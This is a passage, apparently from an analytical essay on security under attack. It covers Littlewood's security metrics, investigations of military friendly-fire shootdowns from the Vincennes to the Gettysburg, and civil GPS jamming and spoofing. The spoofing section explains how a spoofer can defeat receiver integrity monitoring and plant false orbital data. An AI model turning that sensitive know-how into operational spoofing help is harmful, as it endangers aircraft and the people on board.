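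Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about passwords. An attacker who works through a finite list without repeating herself rules out one password with each wrong guess, and she could sell the list of failures to another attacker before she has broken into anything. They also ask whether enough effort always succeeds. If *R*(*e*) levels off above zero, some systems would survive an attacker with unlimited resources. This is the case when the 0.1 percent represents doubt about whether a flaw exists at all.

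If several attackers are alike and independent and none of them learns, only their total effort matters, so a thousand people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues find this hard to believe, because people who work separately may all try the same obvious things, while a team can agree to try different ones.

They concede that it may matter less than it seems whether an attacker invents a new input or nature produces one that the designers should have expected, because the owner is surprised either way. That is an argument for continuing to use probability, with suspicion about the details. But they see one firm difference. Reliability engineers can usually assume a fixed pattern of use, while an attacker will drop a line of attack that stops working and switch to one that nobody anticipated.

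Effort is hard to measure in practice. The owner cannot see the hours an attacker spends on a copy of the system at home, and there is no obvious way to compare a month of an expert's time with a large bribe. Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers target a real system, recording what they did and interviewing them afterwards. In a follow-up with nearly the same title, *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) used two experiments to investigate the problems of measuring effort and reward.

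## Accident investigations of military crews under attack

Models of guards and attackers rest on very little data. There is a fuller record of military crews working under attack, at least when something goes badly wrong and investigators write down what each person saw and did. In three well-documented cases, American forces mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, two coalition aircraft in 2003 and a US Navy jet in 2024. Each crew was expecting an enemy missile or aircraft, and the published findings do not report that an enemy had sent any of them a false signal.

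### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters, investigating reports that Revolutionary Guard speedboats were attacking merchant ships. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can automate most steps from tracking a target to firing at it. Its radar operators mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the screen. Two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

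The Navy's official inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. The system showed the aircraft gaining height, as an airliner does after takeoff, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, goes through several explanations for the gap:

- Scenario fulfillment. The Navy and Congress concluded that the crew expected an Iranian air attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to it. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.
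- A missing indicator. Aegis did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost the argument.
- A reused number. Aegis labels each contact with a track number. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the computer switched the airliner from 4474 to 4131, a number that a nearby ship, the USS *Sides*, had entered. It then gave 4474 to a Navy jet that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. An officer who asked what 4474 was doing would have heard, correctly, that it was descending.
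- A misread column. Somebody may have taken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a shrinking altitude.

Only the first of these problems required an enemy; the others could have happened in an exercise, although someone would then have had time to ask again. The Navy's sea trials of Aegis had done little to reveal such problems. Threats came from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test range tipped off the crew that something was about to happen, so the crew could roughly predict what was coming, when and from where. The trials were therefore close to a static test, in which the attacks do not respond to the defense.

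Gene Rochlin, who co-wrote the 1987 carrier study, discussed the *Vincennes* shootdown in his book *Trapped in the Net* (1997). Navy crews say that someone "has the bubble" when that person has a working mental picture of the ship, its weapons and everything around it. Rochlin saw the shootdown as a case of a crew losing that picture while fighting speedboats in cramped waters with a system designed for the open ocean, and he thought "operator error" was a poor description of what happened.

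The habits he had seen on carriers were also harder to apply here. Unlike a deck hand who stops flight operations, the captain of the *Vincennes* had no safe state to fall back on, because waiting could also kill people. Just over a year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the *Stark* had never fired in her own defense. Still, the situation did not lead everyone to the same mistake. David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides* that day, wrote in the Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had judged the aircraft no threat.

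### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. In its best-known failure of the 1991 Gulf War, it failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The system had been running continuously for so long that its timing had drifted, and it could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists had already written a patch. According to Ding, they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

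During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries mistakenly targeted friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have been heading for them. Testers had known that Patriot could misclassify aircraft this way, but nobody had corrected the fault and operators' training did not cover it. A different fault led to the loss of the F/A-18. When several Patriot radars stood close together and tracked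 the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. Extra radars, which should have improved the crews' picture, had made it less accurate without any Iraqi interference.

Both cases involved identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio sends a query to an aircraft, which returns a coded reply if it is friendly. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly and that the problem had already come up in training exercises. Its members wrote that they remained puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Patriot radars had also locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly in the airspace the radars covered.

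The task force also wanted operators to have more control over firing, since inexperienced crews had relied heavily on the computer. Ding doubts that this would have made much difference, because even an experienced operator with a minute to spare has little basis for overruling the computer when the identification data is bad. The Army Research Laboratory eventually reached a similar view. It began a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to study operators' alertness and discipline, and ended by warning against blaming them too much.

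The Patriot's friendly-fire record looks much worse per engagement than per flight. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 percent. Leaving out the F-16, at which no Patriot fired, makes it two in eleven, or 18 percent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, by the task force's figure, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 flights. The rate per flight is more useful to a pilot about to take off, and the rate per engagement to an officer deciding whether to fire.

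The two numbers are compatible because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Nine of the eleven firings were at real missiles. The other two were mistakes among 41,000 friendly flights, so the system wrongly fired on only one flight in 20,500, but almost a fifth of its targets were friendly. For only one firing in a hundred to be wrong, the system could have fired on no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000. The defense was built for a heavy missile attack, and its crews trusted the software because such an attack would leave no time for anything else, but most of what it tracked during the war was friendly aircraft.

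### How the *Gettysburg* shot down a Super Hornet

Researchers built HRO theory on organizations like the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group, a carrier with its aircraft and escort ships. During its deployment from September 2024 to May 2025, the group fought the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. It lost three F/A-18 Super Hornets and collided with a merchant ship. Nobody died in the four incidents. The Navy released its investigations on December 4, 2025, with many passages blacked out.

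The first loss came a week after the group entered the Red Sea. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which ran the group's air defenses, had operated with the carrier on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) recounts that commanders had planned a ten-day group sail, in which the ships practice as a team, but cut it to two days because the East Coast was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea. An official in the group told investigators that they had no chance to find out that something did not work and try something else, and that they ticked off one item and went on to the next.

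The equipment was also unreliable. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. The cruiser's IFF failed intermittently and in several ways, such as showing stale data. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the people on watch that night did not know IFF was not working.

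The following sequence comes mainly from Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the 152-page investigation. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time on December 21, although it was already December 22 in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.

- About 5 p.m. The group launches its first strike on Houthi targets. The *Gettysburg* had no part in the planning. Several people in her combat information center, the room from which a warship fights, do not understand the timing or how the jets will return. Not every unit has received the air-defense brief.
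- From about 6 to just after 9 p.m. Link 16 is down.
- Later that evening. The Houthis respond sooner than the group expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders switch more strike jets to defending the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, is surprised by the change and calls his superiors to voice concern.
- Before 11:25. The jets head home. On the *Gettysburg* the watch is changing over, and a helicopter landing requires the crew to reduce the coverage of the main radar. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft has also developed a fault. Some radio messages go unacknowledged, and the cruiser's team comes to believe that every friendly aircraft has landed.
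- 11:25. Two Super Hornets appear as "unknown", and the team takes them for cruise missiles. The cruiser fires. The crew of the first jet, a tanker, assume that the missile is meant for a drone until it turns towards them. They eject.
- Ninety-two seconds later, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), the ship fires on a second jet, which had just taken fuel from the first. The missile's motor burns out and it passes about 100 feet away.

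The cruiser's team was also targeting a third jet. Someone on board shouted "abort", WHRO (2025) reports, and that stopped it.

Elsewhere in the group, a lawyer was the first to see that something was wrong, noticing at 11:25 that a supposed cruise missile had friendly markings on the screen. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." It was almost five minutes before the battle watch captain ordered anyone to hold or cease fire. An immediate order might have come in time for the second shot, although 92 seconds is not long for a message to get from an alarmed pilot to a crew that believes it is under attack. The shout that worked came from inside the room, and it is the nearest thing in the case to the deck hand's right to stop flight operations.

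The crew of the *Gettysburg* could have recognized the jets from the data link, the IFF replies, either of two radars, the flight plan, a radio call or a count of the aircraft already on deck. The Washington Times (2025) quotes investigators on "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. But these redundant safeguards were far from independent. The group's long separation affected both how well the crew knew the flight plan and whom they thought to call. The early Houthi response changed the plan and added to the radio traffic. People who did not know that IFF was broken took an aircraft's silence as evidence that it was hostile.

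Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that action at several levels could have prevented it. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. TWZ quotes them as naming the defects in IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, which seems to conflict with The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, took some of the blame when he signed off the report, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from the state of its equipment and its lack of practice.

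Seck reports that the jet crew's descriptions of the shootdown reached social media, which annoyed their leaders. Investigators attributed the leak to the crew's belief that nobody was doing anything to prevent another shootdown. An organization that is good at learning from near misses would have discussed that concern internally.

### The collision and the other two jets

On the night of February 12, 2025, the *Truman* hit the merchant ship *Besiktas-M* near Port Said, at the Mediterranean end of the Suez Canal. The *Truman* was not under attack there. It was doing 19 knots through crowded water, much faster than planned, and investigators found that its captain had left safe navigation to subordinates. They also mentioned fatigue and a "just get it done" atmosphere, both of which may have been partly due to the weeks in the Red Sea. Had the course differed by one degree, the collision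 could have killed eight sailors in a space near the point of impact.

The enemy probably contributed little to the *Truman* collision, since ships have similar accidents in peacetime. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Ding recounts that its crew was also exhausted and understaffed, and found the ship's touch-screen steering controls confusing.

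An enemy attack contributed directly to the loss of a Super Hornet on April 28. Sailors in the hangar had just removed the jet's chocks and chains to tow it inside when the carrier, warned of an incoming ballistic missile, began a hard turn at 30 knots. The jet's brakes failed to hold on a deck whose non-skid coating had worn out, and the jet and its tow tractor went overboard. The sailors on the jet and the tractor both jumped clear. Navy investigators found the turn reasonable and everyone's actions within standard procedures, but communication between the bridge, flight deck control and the hangar had been poor. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the jet was worth more than $36 million.

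The Houthis could not have known about the brakes, so in one respect this was an ordinary chance failure. But because of the missile, the crew could not choose when to turn. In peacetime, a carrier's crew can warn the hangar before a turn and wait until the chains are back on.

The third jet was lost on May 6, when an arresting wire failed during a landing. The two aviators ejected with minor injuries. The repeated checks on arresting gear that impressed the researchers in 1987 covered its settings, but the problem here was a missing washer. Without it, a damper in the engine of wire number four came apart, possibly days or weeks before the accident. The crew missed the damage during maintenance the day before and again in that day's inspection.

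*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the loss to poor maintenance, low manning, limited knowledge and insufficient training, and adds that high tempo and combat conditions contributed to a strained environment. That seems about right. Combat did not remove the washer, but it may explain why a tired, short-handed crew twice failed to notice that it was missing. The ship had spent 52 days in round-the-clock combat operations that spring.

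### Friendly fire in 2026

Air defenses have hit friendly aircraft again since then. On March 2, 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defenses, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that people familiar with the incident later pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

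Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, describes an Iranian state television interview in which three masked pilots took credit for the misidentification. They said the Kuwaitis became confused when the pilots flew two old F-5 jets into Kuwait to attack an American base. If that is true, real enemy aircraft caused the confusion and nobody needed to forge a signal. But the pilots had every reason to boast, and the official record is thin. In late September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The entry on the three jets in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still relies on CENTCOM's March announcement.

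On December 4, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet. These incidents confirm that such mistakes keep happening, but they don't yet provide much evidence about why.

### What the enemy did, and whom to blame

The enemy contributed to the three investigated shootdowns by putting crews under pressure. Crews had minutes or less, they had reason to fear for their lives, and a dot on the screen could plausibly have been a missile. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the threat of attack matters even if every instrument works correctly. Suppose a missile is three times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce what a crew sees. If one contact in a thousand is a missile, a contact that looks like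 this is still friendly more than 99 percent of the time. If half of all contacts are missiles, the probability that this one is a missile is 75 percent. If the crew believes that every friendly aircraft has landed, and so puts the odds that an unknown contact is a missile at 99 to 1 before looking closely, the probability is 99.7 percent.

The reasoning is sound in all three cases, though on the *Gettysburg* it started from a false belief. The Houthis did not plant that belief, but they made it dangerous, because a cruiser that loses track of a jet in peacetime does not shoot at it. An enemy that deliberately sends false signals would be attacking a different part of the process, and these investigations contain no evidence on how crews cope with that.

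The Navy says that the crews lacked practice together and that the losses were preventable. This is largely right. Nearly everything that went wrong on the *Gettysburg* was a failure to report faults, rehearse, speak up or know what was going on, all of which high-reliability organizations (HROs) are supposed to do. But if the crew was not following HRO practices, the case cannot show that they fail under attack. It does suggest that they are hard to keep up in wartime. The cruiser was away from the carrier for much of the deployment while the fighting went on, and the group went into combat without the training it had planned. The carrier with the shortened workup in the 1980s was in a similar position, but it faced a final exercise rather than live missiles.

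Ding blames how the Pentagon buys software. In the "waterfall" method, contractors write down the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence, and the system's users have little say until it is too late to change much. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. On this view, both the Navy and the HRO researchers should have begun their explanations with the design, since no amount of drill gives an operator an indicator that the designers left out. The *Gettysburg* case, which is not one of Ding's cases, partly supports him. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

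Yet the same officer said that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy over 200 times before the shootdown. If faulty software were enough by itself, more ships would probably have shot down friendly aircraft. The *Gettysburg*'s crew was also new to the area and out of practice with its carrier. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because nobody has published how many other crews had the same faults and nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

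Accident investigations generally lack a comparison group. Investigators find fatigue, broken equipment and muddled messages on the ship that fired, but they rarely look for the same problems on ships that came home without incident. The early HRO researchers had the opposite problem, since they studied only organizations with good records. Ding tries to supply a contrast with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run provided planning software for the evacuation, which it had developed in close contact with users. When a surge of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a software error would have done less harm than in his other cases. The software was also a scheduling tool that no enemy is known to have attacked.

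Another weakness is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who also learned how the events had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The *Gettysburg* investigators, who knew whose jets they were, judged the captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. He had only the part that a tired team had passed on, and some of that was wrong. The shootdown was preventable in the sense that many different actions would have prevented it, but it is much less clear whether anyone could have known beforehand which of them was needed.

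Evidence gathered before an accident avoids this problem. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, published criticisms of Aegis testing three weeks after the *Vincennes* fired, but it had done the interviews between September 1987 and March 1988. Such timing is rare. Ding also points out that boards of inquiry consist mostly of military operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials. The official 153-page *Vincennes* report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

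The Navy's next steps produced better evidence that practice helps, because they led to an experiment with a control group. Besides adopting HRO practices on its Aegis ships, the Navy paid for a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, in which psychologists studied teams in simulated air-defense battles. In one experiment from the program, *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained naval teams to notice rising stress and change how they communicated, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved and outperformed the control group, although a simulator cannot make people fear for their lives and its enemy follows a script.

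The *Gettysburg* is the same class of cruiser as the *Vincennes*, and its crew had the benefit of 36 years of those reforms, but they had not practiced enough recently with the people they were defending. The Navy has started 15 new training initiatives since the *Gettysburg* shootdown, which may help future crews if there are enough oilers to support their training.

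## Measurements of satellite-navigation jamming and spoofing

False satellite-navigation signals have reached civil aircraft in large numbers since September 2023. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials contributed, found no targeted attack on a civil aircraft. It attributed almost all the spoofing to armed forces trying to divert drones, missiles and ships. Airliners apparently were not the targets, which limits what their crews' experience can show about a deliberate attack.

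### How a receiver finds its position

GPS is the American system. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way, and pilots tend to call them all GPS. Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with the time and data about its own orbit. The receiver slides its own copy of the code along until the two match, which shows how long the signal took to arrive. Multiplying this delay by the speed of light gives a distance. If we ignore corrections for the atmosphere, the measurement from satellite *i* is

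*ρᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *c* × *b*,

where *sᵢ* is the satellite's position, *x* the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. The clock matters because light travels 300 meters in a millionth of a second. Position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving the equations gives the exact time as well as the position, and aircraft designers have made use of both.

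The satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometers up, and the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A signal sent with the same effective power from 200 kilometers away is therefore about 10,000 times as strong at the receiver.

*Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (European Space Agency, 2026) explains that jamming makes the blue dot on a phone's map disappear, while spoofing puts it in the wrong place. NBAA (2024), the American business aviation association, considers jamming a fairly small risk for most business aircraft, because they can revert to inertial systems, which track an aircraft's movements from a known starting point. It is far more worried about spoofing, because the aircraft's systems go on treating the wrong data as valid. A crew that sees a blank display knows to use the backup, but a believable wrong position gives them no such cue, and pilots spend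 years learning to trust their instruments over their own senses.

Military spoofers often jam the real signals with noise first, then broadcast false signals slightly stronger than the noise. The receiver starts searching for satellites, finds only the false signals and calculates a normal signal-to-noise ratio.

Receivers check for bad data using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which recalculates the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one of the answers fits its data much better than the rest, the satellite left out is probably faulty. This works well when one satellite fails by chance and the signals are independent. But a spoofer can choose a false position, calculate what every *ρᵢ* would be there, and send the whole set from one transmitter. The measurements then agree with one another, so the check finds nothing wrong.

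### One false signal in an airliner

OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential aircraft systems that use GPS. In 2024, false signals caused the navigation systems of many flights over the eastern Mediterranean to show their position as Beirut airport.

The aircraft's clock takes its time from GPS, so spoofing may make it jump into the past or well into the future. Pilots and controllers exchange text messages that carry a time stamp from this clock. One of the two common message systems can reject messages that appear too old or appear to come from the future, and the crew must then use the radio instead.

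The navigation computer compares several sources of position and tends to choose the one that reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report very high accuracy. The computer could correct itself using radio beacons on the ground, but it looks up their locations in a database and rejects any that seem too far away, so a false position makes it reject the beacons that would correct it. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 also blend GPS into their results, although they keep a purely inertial position that spoofing does not affect. If the computer accepts the false position, the autopilot may turn the aircraft off its route without the crew noticing. In September 2023, one aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base.

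Spoofing also affects the enhanced ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored terrain map. A false GPS altitude can trigger a "pull up" warning when the ground is miles below, sometimes long after the aircraft has left the spoofing area. Certain weather radars get their GPS data from this system, and some crews reported that large storm clouds straight ahead did not appear on the radar.

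Finally, the aircraft broadcasts its position to controllers and other aircraft through a system called ADS-B, which uses only GPS. Anyone relying on these broadcasts may see the aircraft in the wrong place.

When a crew drifts off course, the computer's cross-check, the terrain warning and a controller's screen would normally catch the mistake. A false GPS signal corrupts all three. This is a common-cause failure, so multiplying the small probabilities that each safeguard fails on its own understates the risk that they all fail together. Deselecting GPS in the navigation computer protects only that computer, because the receiver still feeds the other systems, but many pilots believed it would prevent the whole failure. Ordinary ground radar, the radio altimeter (which measures height directly), pure inertial navigation and the pilot's wristwatch still worked because each had its own source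 of information.

Spoofing can continue to cause position errors after an aircraft leaves the affected area. A receiver stores each satellite's orbital data with an expiry time. If a spoofer transmits false orbits dated several hours ahead, the receiver may keep them as the newest it has. At first the position looks right, because the spoofer did not imitate the satellites overhead. An hour or more later, satellites it did imitate rise, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits, and the position becomes wrong again. OPSGROUP suspects that this happened to a United flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024, whose recorded track was jagged for the entire journey after an early encounter with spoofing. Only a full reset reliably clears the false data, and crews often cannot do one in the air.

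### Learning to ignore "pull up"

Terrain warnings have helped make it very rare for a crew to fly a working aircraft into the ground. They work because pilots react at once and discuss the warning later. In July 2024, when hundreds of flights a day were receiving false GPS signals, OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024) reported that crews were "starting to get used to ignoring" warnings they had once always followed. The full report in September described crews who distrusted warnings and reacted late. Some crews switched off the map-based warnings while cruising, where their airline allowed it.

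Ignoring a terrain warning is sensible at cruising altitude, where a sudden climb can slow the aircraft towards a stall, injure passengers who are not wearing seat belts and take the aircraft into someone else's path. Near the ground, ignoring one could be fatal. The older, basic warnings use the radio altimeter, so they remain accurate after spoofing, and the workgroup tells crews to obey them without delay. Crews are supposed to review the difference before they start the approach. In effect, they must then tell warnings apart by the sensor each one uses, possibly at night and with other faults on the display.

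Pilots also described what the workgroup calls spoofing fatigue: "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". Preoccupation with failure, the first of the five HRO habits, is hard to keep up when anomalies occur on every flight and everybody already knows the cause.

The evidence for the habit comes mostly from crews' own accounts. One control center, which the report does not name, recorded 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024. Of these, 382 involved aircraft that could no longer navigate alone and needed headings from a controller. Only 36 involved a terrain warning, and eight involved an uncoordinated climb. These numbers may understate a problem that the workgroup calls "astounding", because a controller may never hear about a warning that the pilots ignore, and many warnings go off after the aircraft has left the sector.

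About 70 percent of the 1,997 crew members who answered the workgroup's survey rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme. Worried pilots were probably more likely to respond. Officials quoted by The Wall Street Journal (2024) said that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks, although dealing with false data and alerts could distract pilots in a more serious emergency.

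### How much interference there is

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) divides these into 25,756 reports of jamming, up 58 percent, and 10,497 of spoofing, up 375 percent. Such a count depends on someone noticing the interference, identifying it correctly and filing a report.

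The workgroup's main figure comes from researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services, who ran algorithms over aircraft broadcasts (ADS-B data) to find aircraft with false positions. They estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights between July 15 and August 15, 2024, nearly four times the number of ICAO's spoofing reports over 21 months. The two datasets do not cover the same traffic, so the ratio is rough, but many affected flights clearly go unreported. The Zurich method also misses some, and it could trace only 17,000 of the flights to the region where the spoofing began. Cyprus's airspace had the most, with 5,655.

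These numbers tend to change as people repeat them. OPSGROUP puts the August average at about 1,500 spoofed flights a day, although 41,000 flights over that month come to about 1,300 a day. The Wall Street Journal, using analyses from the same researchers, gave more than 1,100. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, cites OPSGROUP for a figure of more than 3,000 incidents a day, including jamming. All three sources report that interference grew several times over within the year.

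These counts do not measure the risk of an accident, and thousands of safe landings by spoofed flights do not show that the risk is small. If the true rate were one accident in 14,000 spoofed flights, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a month with no accidents among the 41,000 flights. Airliners normally have a fatal accident about once in several million flights, so a month without accidents is compatible with spoofing having made flying a hundred times as dangerous. A full year without accidents at 1,500 spoofed flights a day would rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about one in 180,000.

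Accidents can also be hard to classify. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, in December 2024, but Russian air-defense fire then damaged the aircraft, and 38 people died. Counts of interference can't show whether the lost signal contributed to the accident, which is a question for investigators.

### Twenty minutes over the North Sea

At about six in the evening on November 9, 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea and the Netherlands lost GPS. Seven crews reported navigation problems while approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A KLM crew said both of its GPS systems had failed, and controllers guided all seven planes down safely (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack*).

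Reports differ on how many aircraft the interference affected. Van der Ceelen (2026), in *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*, cites about fifty from the tracking site GPSwise. HEXBIRD, a group that analyzes flight data, reports about 80 in 19 minutes in *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*. Martinsen (2026), in *140 fly ramt af jamming*, reports more than 140 across the North Sea, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. The counts probably cover different areas and use different thresholds for signal quality.

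As HEXBIRD notes, the best-known public map of interference stayed green that day. GPSJAM's *FAQ* explains how its author makes the map. He divides the world into hexagons and calculates, for each day,

100 × (*bad* − 1) / (*good* + *bad*),

where *bad* is the number of aircraft that reported low navigation accuracy in the hexagon and *good* the number that reported high accuracy. Below 2 percent, the hexagon is green; above 10 percent, it is red. Twenty minutes is one seventy-second of a day. If traffic is even, then even a jammer that knocks out GPS on every aircraft in the hexagon for 20 minutes affects only about 1.4 percent of the day's flights. It would have to keep going for around half an hour to turn the hexagon yellow, and for nearly two and a half hours to turn it red. At a busy time of day, or in a hexagon with few flights, a shorter burst could be enough.

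Subtracting one aircraft prevents a single faulty receiver from coloring a hexagon with little traffic, but it also hides a single jammed aircraft. A spoofed receiver that reports high accuracy may count as good. A red hexagon does not prove jamming, since parts of Texas appear red because military training aircraft block their own antennas during steep maneuvers.

The map also describes conditions at altitude, where an aircraft may be in line of sight of a jammer hundreds of kilometers away. People on the ground may notice nothing. In an article that RNTF's *ADS-B interference mapping and GNSS* (2026) excerpts, Maksim Barodzka warns against taking comfort from this, since ground equipment close to the jammer may be worse off than the aircraft and have fewer backups. (He works for a company in the field, and RNTF, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, campaigns for alternatives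 to GPS.)

### Who was responsible

Short bursts of interference are hard to trace. The curve of the Earth limits ground sensors to a range of tens of kilometers, as *Jammer on the Horizon* points out, and the interference may stop before the authorities get equipment to the right place. Aircraft can serve as sensors instead. An aircraft below about 2,400 meters has no line of sight to a sea-level transmitter 200 kilometers away, so the altitudes at which aircraft lose GPS roughly indicate the source's distance. HEXBIRD used a line-of-sight calculation to place the North Sea jammer at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel.

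Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, three of them an arms convoy with a naval escort. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) calls the episode an act of electronic warfare against NATO. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely, and a Dutch inspectorate is investigating, but nobody has proved that the ships were responsible. Even if they were, they might have jammed GPS to protect the convoy from drones, so locating the source would not show whether anyone meant to harm the airliners.

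The evidence about the Baltic episode of November 21 and 22 is weaker. According to *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden* (Andersen, 2026), Sweden's air traffic control provider said that pilots had trouble near Finland's Åland islands but that there were no problems over Stockholm's Arlanda airport. The Swedish Transport Agency called the weekend serious and said it was probably the first time it had seen so much jamming over several days. The tracking service Flightradar24 estimated that 40 to 50 percent of flights to and from Arlanda had experienced interference. All three accounts could be right if aircraft lost GPS on the way to or from Arlanda rather than at the airport.

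*У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm and declined to blame a foreign state without evidence. A Danish naval officer who studies military affairs suspects Russia. The interference coincided with a drone attack on a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland. An analyst quoted in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) thinks the interference came from a ship with its tracker switched off.

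Attribution is much firmer when someone removes the transmitter. In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused Black Sea oil rig that Russian forces were using for spoofing, and data from two companies then showed a marked drop in nearby spoofing.

### Ships

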